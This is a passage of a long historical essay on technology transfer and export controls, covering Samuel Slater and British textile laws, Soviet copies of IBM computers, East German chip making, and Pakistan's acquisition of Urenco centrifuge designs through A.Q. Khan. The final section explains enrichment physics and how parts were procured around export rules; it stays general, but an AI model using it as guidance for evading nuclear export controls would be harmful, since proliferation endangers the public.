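The American cotton industry began with a trained man and no machine, whereas China had received finished Tu-4s without the training that came from building them. In November 1789 Samuel Slater, a former overseer in an English cotton mill, landed in New York with the details of Richard Arkwright's spinning system memorized. British law forbade him to leave and anyone to ship him the machinery. Thirteen months later he had a mill running in Rhode Island. But the industry stayed tiny for another seventeen years, and it grew rapidly only when trade bans and war kept British cloth out of American shops.

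### What Britain forbade

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) lists ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. The earliest protected the frames used to knit stockings. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice a worker in any British or Irish manufacture to emigrate, and acts of 1774 and 1781 extended the export ban to cotton machinery.

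According to a notice in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, anyone who recruited a worker for a foreign employer faced a fine of £500 and a year in prison. A second offence carried a fine of £1,000 per worker and two years in prison. The export ban covered parts and models as well as whole machines, according to The Gazette.

Many manufacturers took their own precautions by closing their doors to strangers. Jeremy compares their mills, with high walls and a gatehouse, to medieval castles. One Norfolk manufacturer let foreigners in, believing that seeing a very complicated machine would discourage them from copying it.

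These controls did not work well against people. A customs officer could open a crate, but he had to take a passenger's word for his trade, and Slater said he was a farm labourer. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. The American customs officers asked how he had got away without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that an oath is made by whoever demands it, not by the person who swears it to get by. The officers laughed and had him repeat the line while they wrote it down.

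### Machines that nobody could run

Americans were trying to get British spinning machines before independence, and they managed early to get the simplest, the spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine that spun several threads at once. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in 1774 and built the first known jenny in Philadelphia within about a year. In April 1775, a Philadelphia magazine published an illustration of a version by a second builder, Christopher Tully.

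The more advanced machines were much harder to get working. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, which could spin finer thread than the jenny, from England to Philadelphia. Hague tried to assemble it but failed. Jeremy concludes that a country needed a mechanic who already knew a new technology in order to adopt it. Once the country had adopted it, drawings and samples were enough to pass on later improvements.

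Moses Brown, a Quaker merchant in Providence, had a similar problem. In 1788 a Massachusetts man who had inspected another owner's machines sent Brown two spinning frames, but when Slater arrived, Brown's equipment did not work.

Arkwright's frame, patented in 1769, passed cotton between pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before and drawing the fibres into a thinner strand. The machine then twisted the strand and wound it onto a bobbin. William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for an American patent on a version of the frame in June 1790. His design included two later English improvements, so he was well informed. But it seems to have had only two pairs of rollers, while Arkwright's had four, and this would have severely limited how far it could draw out the cotton.

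British engineers and manufacturers disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy a machine. In the 1820s Henry Maudslay, a leading London toolmaker, told Parliament that the French could copy the new textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk thought that even a model was not enough and that copying required a full-size machine. The Manchester engineer William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines and "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that Maudslay was judging foreigners by his own workshop, which had precision metal-cutting tools that they lacked. The men from the textile districts are the better witnesses, though they had a motive to tell Parliament that their machines were hard to copy.

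### Slater in Rhode Island

Slater had risen from apprentice to overseer in a mill that used Arkwright's system, according to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*. He therefore knew how to run the machines and manage the people who tended them. He decided to go to America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to John Hague and was supporting a society to promote manufactures. Before leaving his employer, he memorised the smallest details of the equipment. American Heritage's *Technology Transfer* adds that he told his mother only a few hours before he sailed on 13 September 1789.

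Slater heard about Brown's useless equipment in New York and offered his services. Brown replied, "If thou canst do this thing, I invite thee to Rhode Island," according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago*. Brown supplied the money, and David Wilkinson and other local craftsmen helped Slater rebuild the spinning frame. The mill began work in December 1790 with only about 70 spindles, the rotating parts that each spin one thread.

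Slater had worked with these machines for years, yet he still needed about a year to reproduce them, even with a willing investor and capable metalworkers. The same investor had already failed without someone of his experience. This is good evidence that America lacked the necessary skill in 1789, but Slater probably did not save the country many years. Pollard was already close, and other British workers were arriving, so someone else would probably have started a working Arkwright mill during the 1790s if Slater had stayed in Derbyshire.

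His most useful contribution may have been training workers. An old industrial history reproduced by the blogger RCK (2014) describes men leaving his mill to found rival ones, including mills at Pomfret, Connecticut, and Union Village, New York. It also says development was slow for the first ten years.

### Lowell and the power loom

Slater's mill made thread, but people still wove the cloth by hand. According to the Rhode Island Historical Society's *Rhode Island and the Industrial Revolution*, Brown's firm reported 7,823 yards of handwoven cotton and linen cloth for ten months of 1791. By 1835, a single power loom at Lowell, Massachusetts, could weave more yards of coarse cloth than that in ten months.

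The town took its name from Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant who obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810 and 1811. Jeremy counts this among the most effective industrial espionage in Britain's early mills. Lowell was not a mechanic, and he came home with knowledge of the design but no loom. He and other Boston investors founded a company at nearby Waltham and hired Paul Moody, an experienced machine builder, to make one. Moody had it working in 1814, about three years after Lowell's visits. The investors spent some of that time raising money, and Britain and the United States were at war from 1812, so the delay does not show how hard the loom was to build.

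Lowell was copying a technology still new in Britain, where the number of power looms rose from 14,000 in 1820 to 55,000 in 1830. His Waltham mill went further than many British ones by spinning thread and weaving cloth under one roof, while many British spinners sold their yarn to others. American mills sold more than half their output as yarn in 1810 but less than a tenth by 1830. The Waltham company also put much of its capital into building machinery, so the mill became a source of industrial capacity for others.

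### What released the spindles

Levi Woodbury, the US Treasury secretary, collected figures on American spindles in 1836. The growth rates below are based on those figures, which appear in his *Tables and Notes on the Cultivation, Manufacture, and Foreign Trade of Cotton*.

| Year | Spindles | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 70 | |
| 1805 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 1807 | 8,000 | 33% |
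| 1809 | 31,000 | 97% |
| 1811 | 80,000 | 61% |
| 1815 | 130,000 | 13% |
| 1820 | 220,000 | 11% |
| 1825 | 800,000 | 29% |

In December 1807, Congress responded to British and French interference with neutral trade by imposing an embargo that barred American ships from trading with foreign countries. The number of spindles nearly quadrupled in the next two years. *Growth and Welfare in the American Past*, by the economic historians North, Anderson and Hill, explains that prices of manufactured goods rose sharply because Americans could no longer buy from the countries at war, and merchants with idle ships moved their money into mills (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4373*, 2023). At the $60 of capital per spindle that Woodbury gives for 1810, the 72,000 spindles added by 1811 would have cost about $4.3 million. Slater's knowledge of the machines could not provide that capital,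 and few merchants had reason to invest it before 1808.

Some of the figures are shaky. Woodbury took the number for 1811 from a report that his predecessor Albert Gallatin sent to Congress in 1810, so it must be a forecast. The figure for 1815 looks far too low. A congressional committee counted about 100,000 people in the industry that year, which would mean three workers for every four spindles. Woodbury estimated that a factory making plain cloth needed only one worker for every twenty spindles. Even allowing for hand weavers and machine builders, the spindle count must have missed many mills. Growth was therefore probably much faster than the table suggests during the War of 1812, when the Royal Navy blockaded the coast, and somewhat slower in the early 1820s.

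Woodbury also dates the first great increase to 1806 and 1807, before the embargo. Mills founded in those years would have added spindles later, so the embargo probably sped up an expansion that was already under way.

The War of Independence had also cut Americans off from British goods, between 1775 and 1783, but it produced no permanent cotton mill, even though Philadelphia had people who could build jennies. By 1807 the country had fifteen mills and the people Slater and others had trained, so high prices could draw money into a working industry. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier war was fought partly in Philadelphia and Arkwright's system was then only a few years old. But it suggests that a shortage of British cloth built an industry only where the skill was already present.

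Lowell's stolen design for the power loom may have done more for an established industry in the 1820s than Slater's stolen design had done for a new one in the 1790s. British cloth returned after 1815, and the American industry's growth slowed. Growth recovered in the early 1820s with the ports open, although a tariff protected the mills. Woodbury cites an encyclopaedia that credits the power loom with giving the American mills "great permanency and prosperity".

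### Napoleon's blockade

Historians cannot cleanly separate the effects of protection and knowledge in the American case, because the whole country lost its British supplies at once. Réka Juhász found a better test in France. From 1806 to 1813 Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of Europe. British traders kept smuggling them in, but by detours that lengthened the route to northern France, close to the Channel, much more than the route to the south. Some regions therefore gained strong protection from British yarn and others little, for reasons unrelated to how promising their spinners were.

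*What the Napoleonic wars teach us about protectionism* (Juhasz, 2015) uses thousands of shipping bulletins to trace how trade routes changed, and hundreds of handwritten archival sources to measure the capacity of spinning mills in each region. Juhasz then compared how much capacity each region added. If the regions had lacked only knowledge, the length of the smugglers' detour should not have affected how much they added.

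Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that regions of the French Empire that were better protected from British trade during the Napoleonic Blockade expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than other regions. They still had more of it long after the blockade. They also had higher industrial value added per head until the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later".

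Northern mills, being nearer to Britain, might also have found it easier to recruit British mechanics. But the study compares growth from before the blockade, so a lasting advantage of that kind should not affect the result, and war made recruiting harder. A more serious limit is that protected regions may have attracted mills that would otherwise have opened further south, in which case the blockade moved the industry more than it enlarged it. An earlier version of the study, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2014), partly addresses this by showing that in 1850 France and Belgium, which had both been inside Napoleon's empire, had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries without such protection. That comparison involves only a handful of countries that differed in many other ways.

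In the blog post *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out that French protection continued for decades after the blockade and may have kept French mills behind British ones. Woodbury's sources support this, putting the capital that France needed for the same output in the 1830s at 28 percent or more above the English figure. Later protection covered the whole country, so it cannot explain why some regions had grown faster during the blockade, but it may explain why the new mills survived. Juhász herself has warned against applying the result widely, telling the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument works only for countries behind the leaders and that companies now move technology and people much more easily.

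### Why Britain gave up

In 1824 Parliament began letting skilled workers emigrate, as a committee under the radical MP Joseph Hume had recommended. Jeremy's research in the Board of Trade's records shows that British policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament kept its controls on machinery exports until 1843, though officials licensed many shipments. During those nineteen years, a mechanic could legally move to America and build a machine there that he could not have exported without a licence.

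William Gladstone, the future prime minister, proposed repealing the export ban as President of the Board of Trade, calling it "nugatory", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Exporters shipped machines in pieces. If customs officers seized some parts, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for next to nothing and exported them. Hansard also records that the Earl of Dalhousie told the Lords about a witness who had claimed he could export Edinburgh Castle.

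Earl Stanhope, who opposed the repeal bill, noticed a contradiction. If the ban did nothing, repealing it would not bring British machine makers much new business, yet the government promised them a great deal. He had a point, since the machine makers' own petition predicted orders of at least £300,000 for Lancashire without the ban and no more than a tenth of that with it. Woodbury also thought the ban had delayed American mills and nearly defeated them. He estimated that American machinery cost four to five times as much as English machinery in 1806, about twice as much by 1820, and 40 to 60 percent more by the 1830s. So the ban did raise American costs, but by less as Americans learned to build machines. Woodbury even cites a British review for the claim that English mills were adopting American improvements.

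The petitioners also said that most of the orders still coming in under the ban would be for models. Britain was losing the bulk sales while supplying the models foreign workshops needed to copy its machines. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had ordered in Belgium because of the British law.

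When Britain relaxed the controls on some machines, foreign makers began to lose business. The petitioners reported that workshops in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire. The petitioners stood to profit from the repeal, so their report alone would be weak evidence. But Belgian machine makers, who had no reason to help Gladstone win his vote, had also complained to their minister that English imports were displacing them.

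## Did copying Western computers help or hold back the Soviet bloc?

Belgian workshops did well from copies of British textile machines until Britain allowed the originals to be exported. The Soviet bloc's copies of Western computers had a similar history. Between 1970 and 1997, Soviet and Bulgarian factories built 16,919 mainframes, the large shared computers of the period, to run the same kind of programs as IBM's. After the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,500 users replaced theirs with cheap second-hand IBM machines. These figures come from *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who was chief designer of the series from 1977 to 1990. He had reason to defend it, but he is frank about its failures.

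By the 1980s the Soviet bloc was years behind the West in computing. People still disagree about whether copying IBM caused the lag or whether poor chips would have held back any Soviet design.

### Why the Soviet Union chose IBM's design

In the mid-1960s Soviet plants were making, or preparing to make, at least a dozen kinds of computer. Programs written for one usually would not run on another, and one plant's disk units might not connect to another's machines. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of machines of different speeds that shared one architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. A customer who outgrew a small model could buy a larger one and keep using the same programs. IBM documented its standards so well that American companies such as Amdahl also built clones, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017).

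In 1966 the Soviet radio industry ministry ordered plans for a similar family, which it called Ryad ("row"). The best Soviet computer of the time, the BESM-6, could do about a million operations a second. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which had designed it, drafted the first plan for Ryad, but the ministry decided that the institute was more interested in its own machines. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture instead.

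Those who backed copying IBM's computers mainly wanted its software. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs was about equal to the American stock of 1960. They also wanted a common standard, because IBM used eight bits for each character while the BESM-6 used six and another popular Soviet computer seven, which made it hard to exchange data with the machines that dominated the West. Soviet mathematicians had also found that programs needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory on IBM's architecture as on the BESM-6. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a secret assessment since released, CIA analysts thought the wish to avoid risk had mattered even more. IBM had proved the design, and other Western manufacturers had adapted it successfully.

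The first part of Przhijalkovskiy's history, on the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's site, says that nobody proposed an alternative in 1967. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of Ryad's software and had designed an earlier Soviet computer family, suggested following the machines of the British company ICL and the German company Siemens. Both companies had licensed a design from the American company RCA that was largely compatible with System/360. The Soviet Union could obtain these machines, and the Europeans were ready to help develop them. Lebedev also favoured working with a European company. Their opponents answered that much of the work on IBM's architecture was already done, and that IBM's software was better and could be obtained despite the Western embargo. In December 1969 ministers and leading scientists decided to stay with IBM, and Rameev left the project.

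The main alternative to IBM's design in 1969 was therefore another Western one, and it came with people who could teach it. In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov used declassified archives to study the decision. They conclude that the authorities ignored other options that leading scientists proposed, and that ministries put their own interests first.

The choice may also have been made earlier than the official history suggests. Wade Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a RAND Corporation journal, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the choice to the journal about ten years earlier, which would have been within months of IBM's announcement. If the leak was accurate, the debates of 1967 to 1969 delayed Ryad by several years.

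The designers obtained much of what they used legally. IBM published a lot of its documentation, and the Soviet Union owned some IBM computers that it had imported legally. Those purchases entitled it to join SHARE, a club in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. Time reported that KGB agents had "evidently" taken a System/360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. But the CIA judged that public and proprietary documents had helped the Ryad designers more than any machine.

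### The borrowed software

The software was harder to move than its backers expected. The lowest level of a System/360 was microcode, a stored set of tiny steps that controlled how the circuits carried out each instruction. IBM had written it for its own circuits, and it was almost useless on Soviet ones, which ran at different speeds. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had tried to use it anyway in the ES-1020, the first Ryad model, and that this caused failures in the early machines. The engineers then had to write their own microcode.

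The Soviets and their allies took about as long to move the operating system, the software that manages the whole computer, as IBM had taken to write it. In the notation used for the bomb and other designs, d was about equal to D. The CIA blamed many small differences in hardware and the low morale of young programmers who had to translate other people's work. It also noted that engineers do not easily learn to integrate and test large systems by reading about them. The translated system kept IBM's English commands, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

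Programs for particular jobs, such as accounting or engineering calculations, were easier to move, especially if they were written in standard languages such as FORTRAN or COBOL. East Germany did best, running an unmodified IBM operating system on its ES-1040 without trouble, while Hungarians who tried to run an IBM program on a Soviet ES-1020 failed. But the Soviet Union was slow to provide the manuals, maintenance and advice that users needed. The software library was a real benefit, but it arrived years late.

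### How far behind the copies were

The table compares the year a Western product appeared with the year its Eastern copy did. For the ES-1035 and ES-1087, the copy's date is the year engineers finished or tested the design, which understates the lag.

| Western original | Eastern copy | Lag in years | Copies built |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 mainframe, 1965 | ES-1020, 1972 | 7 | 755 |
| IBM System/370 mainframe, 1971 | ES-1035, 1977 | 6 | 2,138 |
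| Amdahl and Fujitsu mainframes with gate-array chips, 1976 | ES-1087, 1988 | 12 | none in series |
| DEC PDP-11 minicomputer, 1970 | SM series, 1975 or later | 5 or more | no figure |
| DEC MicroVAX processor, 1985 | U80701 (East Germany), 1990 | 5 | no figure |
| Zilog Z80 microprocessor, 1976 | U880 (East Germany), 1980 | 4 | no figure |
| Intel 80286 microprocessor, 1982 | U80601 (East Germany), 1989 | 7 | no figure |
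| IBM PC, 1981 | ES-1840, 1986 | 5 | 7,461 |

DEC was an American company that made minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Its VAX succeeded the PDP-11. A microprocessor puts a computer's whole processing unit on one chip.

Judged only by when products first appeared, the lag did not clearly grow except in the most advanced chips. It looks worse when judged by what customers received. System/370 replaced System/360 from 1971, yet about 95 percent of the ES mainframes built between 1976 and 1980 still copied System/360, a design more than a decade old.

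In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of around fifteen years. Production figures support this forecast for the typical machine. Two models, rated at 0.4 and 1.3 million operations a second, made up nearly 70 percent of the ES mainframes built between 1986 and 1990. The ES-1060, finished in 1977, was already rated at 1.05 million. The largest ES model of the 1980s reached 5.5 million, but factories built only 422.

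### Why a circuit diagram did not yield chips

A circuit diagram shows how the transistors on a chip connect, but not how to make them. A chip maker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, and coats it with a light-sensitive film. Light shining through a patterned mask marks out one layer of the circuit, a step called lithography. Workers etch the pattern, add traces of other elements to change how the silicon conducts, and repeat these steps for each layer. A speck of dust or an impurity can ruin a chip, so chip making requires filtered clean rooms and very pure chemicals. Each mask must also line up almost perfectly with the layers beneath it.

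The Ryad computers used copies of a well-known family of American chips from Texas Instruments. The first Soviet diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. American manufacturers kept their transistors fast by adding traces of gold at exact spots on the chip, which Soviet plants apparently could not do. The extra transistor brought the Soviet chips to about the speed of the basic American ones. The faster American versions also had an extra transistor, and they ran almost twice as fast. The CIA inferred from this that Soviet manufacturing was five to seven years behind, although the designers had the right diagram.

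Other industries also failed to supply what the designers needed. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the chemical industry could not make chip-sealing plastic of consistent quality, so chips often failed, especially in the fan-cooled cabinets of working computers. Factories also lacked precision bearings and good magnetic coatings for disks. In another paper, the CIA found that the Soviet electronics industry could not supply enough integrated circuits for quality production and that years of neglect had left the bloc with poor printers and card readers.

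Copiers can also go wrong by following outdated foreign practice, as may have happened with the ES-1050, the largest of the early models. Soviet plants probably could not make ordinary chips that were fast enough for it, so the designers chose a faster type that ran extremely hot. They mounted these chips on twelve-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of chips. The CIA suggested that Soviet engineers had read many articles praising multilayer boards but missed that American engineers had since lost enthusiasm, because each extra layer increased the share of defective boards. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation.

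The share of working chips on a wafer, called the yield, largely determines what each one costs. A common simple model is

Y = e^(−A × f)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and f is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Because the defects are in the exponent, a plant that is a few times dirtier can get far fewer working chips. Larger chips also suffer more from the same dirt. Western countries coordinated an embargo on the best production equipment, which is why the Soviet collectors smuggled in so much of it alongside the designs.

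### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany had the most advanced chip industry in the bloc, but its machine-tool makers, which were important exporters, were losing sales because their electronic controls were out of date. In 1977 the Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics. Marotz (2014) says in *On the way to world class*, an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, that the leadership responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending.

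In February 1986 the Politburo ordered a memory chip that could store one megabit, or about 35 typed pages. A research centre in Dresden developed it with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. According to Jungle World, a German weekly, East German companies also built much of the equipment themselves, including machines for drawing patterns with electron beams, coating wafers and etching them. This was remarkable for a country of 16 million people, but it meant that one small industry was trying to do the work of many specialised Western and Japanese suppliers.

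On 12 September 1988 the developers handed the U61000 chip to Erich Honecker, the head of state. According to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalogue entry from the computer museum Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, some employees had swapped the original for a similar chip shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original.

Toshiba had been mass-producing megabit chips for two years by then and was developing a four-megabit chip. Dresden made only small quantities, and Marotz estimates that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Dresden began a pre-production series in 1989. That July, IBM opened a four-megabit line at Sindelfingen in West Germany (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

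The yield formula shows how a cost ratio of 100 could arise. The U61000 measured 12.6 by 4.53 millimetres, an area of about 0.57 square centimetres. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, 57 percent of the chips would work. With nine defects per square centimetre, only 0.6 percent would, so each working chip would cost almost a hundred times as much to make. These defect rates are illustrative. The real difference in defect rates was probably smaller, because Dresden also had to spread the cost of its plant over very few chips.

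The state planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, had doubted the programme before the chip appeared. In May 1988, party officials replied that microelectronics was a "strategic task of the first rank" (document reproduced on the history site Chronik der Mauer, 1988). On 30 October 1989, ten days before the Berlin Wall opened, Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) told the Politburo in *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies (reprinted in the journal Zwie-Gespräch, 1995).

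Working samples of the megabit chip came only two years after Toshiba began mass production, which narrowed the lag in one sense. But the machine-tool makers needed chips in quantity at a price that exporters could afford, and the date of the first samples is weak evidence of whether they could get them. The chip also mattered politically to Honecker, who was determined, according to Jungle World, to show it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

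### Did copying cause the lag?

Critics say that copying kept the bloc behind Western designs that were still advancing, and deprived its own designers of support. The CIA partly agreed in its 1980 assessment. It thought that committing to IBM's architecture might bring Soviet designs closer to IBM's while the time lag grew. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, and the agency expected Soviet spies to target IBM itself just to keep the copies compatible.

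The best evidence for the trap comes from Przhijalkovskiy, who defended the project. In the late 1970s his designers wanted gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of logic circuits that the maker adapts to each job by changing the wiring. Soviet chip plants refused because making several hundred types in small batches would be unprofitable. They offered instead to make one or a few types of microprocessor that the designers could program for each task. The designers declined because the new machines would not have been compatible with IBM's or with earlier ES models. They used older chips for the next models and postponed the gate arrays, a choice that he admits "programmed" a growing inferiority.

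Compatibility ruled out a design that Soviet plants were willing to supply. But the chip plants would have made the gate arrays if the planning system had rewarded them for it, and the designers' first choice was as modern as anything in the West.

The comparison with the Soviet-designed BESM-6 also favours the critics of copying. The BESM-6 was in production by 1968, and planners expected their Ryad model rated at 500,000 operations per second only to match it on the Western measure of speed. That model became the troublesome ES-1050, finished in 1973, so six years of copying produced no gain at the top of the range. Engineers who start afresh can design around the parts local factories make well. But the BESM-6 suited scientists more than offices and could not run the programs most customers wanted. Factories built 454 of them between 1967 and 1983, compared with 566 of a single ES model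 between 1983 and 1988.

Two other comparisons suggest that chips mattered more than copying. A Polish team finished its own Ryad computer, the ES-1032, in 1974 with chips from Texas Instruments. The table compares it with the Soviet ES-1033 of 1976, which had the same architecture but Soviet chips.

| | ES-1032 (Poland) | ES-1033 (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
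| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
| Power, in kilovolt-amperes | 23 | 40 |
| Floor space, in square metres | 80 | 120 |

The Polish ES-1032 was much smaller and ran at nearly the same speed on little more than half the power. The chips do not explain the whole difference, because it also had semiconductor memory and better circuit boards, but all of these are matters of manufacturing. Przhijalkovskiy had an interest in blaming the chip makers, who belonged to another ministry. The CIA had no such interest, and it thought the ES-1032's logical design had changed little from the previous Soviet model's.

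Like the Soviet Union, Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi copied IBM's architecture, but they did not fall behind. By 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu were selling fast machines with gate arrays, which IBM did not yet have. The companies had advantages besides their chips, since they could buy from any supplier and Amdahl's founder had been the chief architect of System/360. Still, their success is hard to reconcile with the claim that copying an architecture keeps the copier behind.

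The claim that copying starved original work is harder to judge. Lebedev's institute still developed the Elbrus supercomputers without following IBM. These also ran late, which was one reason planners added a supercomputer to the ES programme in the 1980s. After 1989 the chip plant that made gate arrays supplied them only to Elbrus, which delayed the last large ES model. Original designs therefore faced the same shortages as the copies, and eventually competed with them for the same chips. But no original Soviet computer family received the money and seventy factories that Ryad did, so the comparison can't show what one would have achieved. The Stasi productivity study did find that espionage crowded out East German research, which makes some loss of original work likely.

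The timing also counts against copying as the main cause. Bodrova and Kalinov found that in 1967, five years before the first copies left the factory, the Soviet leadership accepted that the gap was still growing despite earlier attempts to close it. Planners then added problems that had nothing to do with IBM. The Defence Ministry bought no more than a fifth of the ES computers, but it insisted that every one withstand shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, which made them heavier and more expensive.

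Copying Western computers probably helped the Soviet bloc on balance. It gave most Soviet customers one standard and a large stock of programs, some of which users later moved to new IBM machines. But it did not supply the chips, and it left designers less freedom to work around bad ones.

Rameev's European plan might have done better, because ICL and Siemens were offering to help with the engineering. The closest thing to a test of this is the circuit-board plant that the Soviet Union built in Minsk with a French company in the late 1970s, for $55 million. It made a million eight-layer boards a year and supplied the whole ES programme. The engineers of the ES-1050 had copied the idea of multilayer boards from Western journals and had struggled to make theirs reliable.

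## Could export controls stop stolen centrifuge designs?

The Soviet Union largely solved its circuit-board problem with a plant that a French company had helped to build. In the 1970s Pakistan also sought a plant from France, one that would extract plutonium from reactor fuel. The French government cancelled the contract in August 1978, after more than two years of American pressure. But in April a secret Pakistani programme had already enriched its first uranium in centrifuges, using designs that its director had taken from the Netherlands. Iran bought designs of the same family in 1987 and took nineteen years to get its first full group of machines working. Export controls slowed both countries without stopping them, and analysts disagree about how much of the delay the controls caused.

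### Why the number of machines matters

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bombs use about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast with a uranium gas inside. The spin presses the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall slightly harder than the uranium-235, so operators can draw off gas that is richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches only a tiny flow of gas, and only slightly, so engineers link machines into cascades, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity.

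The industry measures this sorting in separative work units. A plant's yearly output is roughly

R = N × u × a

where N is the number of machines, u is the work each does in a year when it runs properly, and a is the fraction of that work the plant achieves in practice. For example, 3,000 machines of one unit each, working at half their potential, do 1,500 units of work a year. The operators could double that by curing the faults, by building another 3,000 machines or by switching to a model twice as good. A stolen design can help with u. But N depends on workshops and materials, and a depends largely on experience.

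According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the early European centrifuges did one unit of enrichment work a year or less, and by 2004 the best were approaching 100. A state that can make only the earliest kind may need a hundred machines to match one of the best.

Making uranium for a few bombs takes much less enrichment work than fueling a power industry. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp warned in Physics Today (2008) that a plant just big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make the uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and that its owner could switch to weapons uranium before other governments had time to respond. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, later estimated that a plant for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025).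 Such a plant is also hard to find because it uses little electricity.

### What Khan brought home

In 1971 British, German and Dutch partners founded Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO in May 1972, according to an extract on the Simon & Schuster website from David Albright's book. FDO worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland.

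In January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost a war with India, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto asked his scientists to build a bomb within three years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan wrote to Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, offering to help with uranium enrichment. They met that December, and Khan criticised the existing plan to use plutonium. *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich, 2006) dates Khan's return to Pakistan to January 1976, while the Nuclear Museum dates it to December 1975.

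Perkovich writes that Khan supplied blueprints for a Urenco enrichment plant and, according to one account, components of at least one centrifuge. A secret Dutch report of July 1979 concluded that he could have gathered all the centrifuge knowledge FDO held. Kernenergie in Nederland (2004) reproduces a passage from the report, which adds that he might have seen drawings of the newest model. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says investigators had previously assumed he took three other models.

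Khan also brought the names of people and companies that could supply parts, and more than three years' experience working alongside the engineers. Fuchs had sent the Soviets documents about the American bomb, and Slater had carried Arkwright's system to Rhode Island in his head. Khan brought both documents and knowledge from experience, which probably helps explain why Pakistan got centrifuges working faster than Iran did.

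The Dutch authorities were slow to respond. In January 1980 a British MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breach, according to Hansard (1980). She replied that she could not discuss the findings of a confidential Dutch report. A Dutch court sentenced Khan to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality and no retrial followed, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016).

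### How Pakistan bought the parts

After India's test, the countries that exported nuclear technology tightened their rules. They concentrated on reactors and complete plants for extracting plutonium, which made Pakistan's negotiations with France difficult. France first insisted on international inspections and then withdrew. Pakistan's centrifuge buyers, however, ordered parts and materials, many of which had ordinary industrial uses.

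In 1976 Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in the Dutch city of Tilburg, supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuge casings. A Dutch government report later mentioned 6,500 such tubes but did not name the supplier. A law student identified the company in an article for his university newspaper, according to an American diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. Governments were also slow to control inverters, the electrical units that drive centrifuges. When the MP Tam Dalyell asked Thatcher what assurances Germany had given about exporting them, she said she knew of no particular assurance (Hansard 1980).

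Khan told a Pakistani television interviewer in 2009 that his team first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached 90 percent by early 1983. He also said he had told President Zia in December 1984 that a weapon was ready (Aftergood 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). By his account, Pakistan first enriched uranium a little over two years after he came home and reached weapons grade after about seven. His dates may be biased, because he had a reputation to protect and a long rivalry with Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Perkovich dates the country's first rudimentary nuclear capability to 1987.

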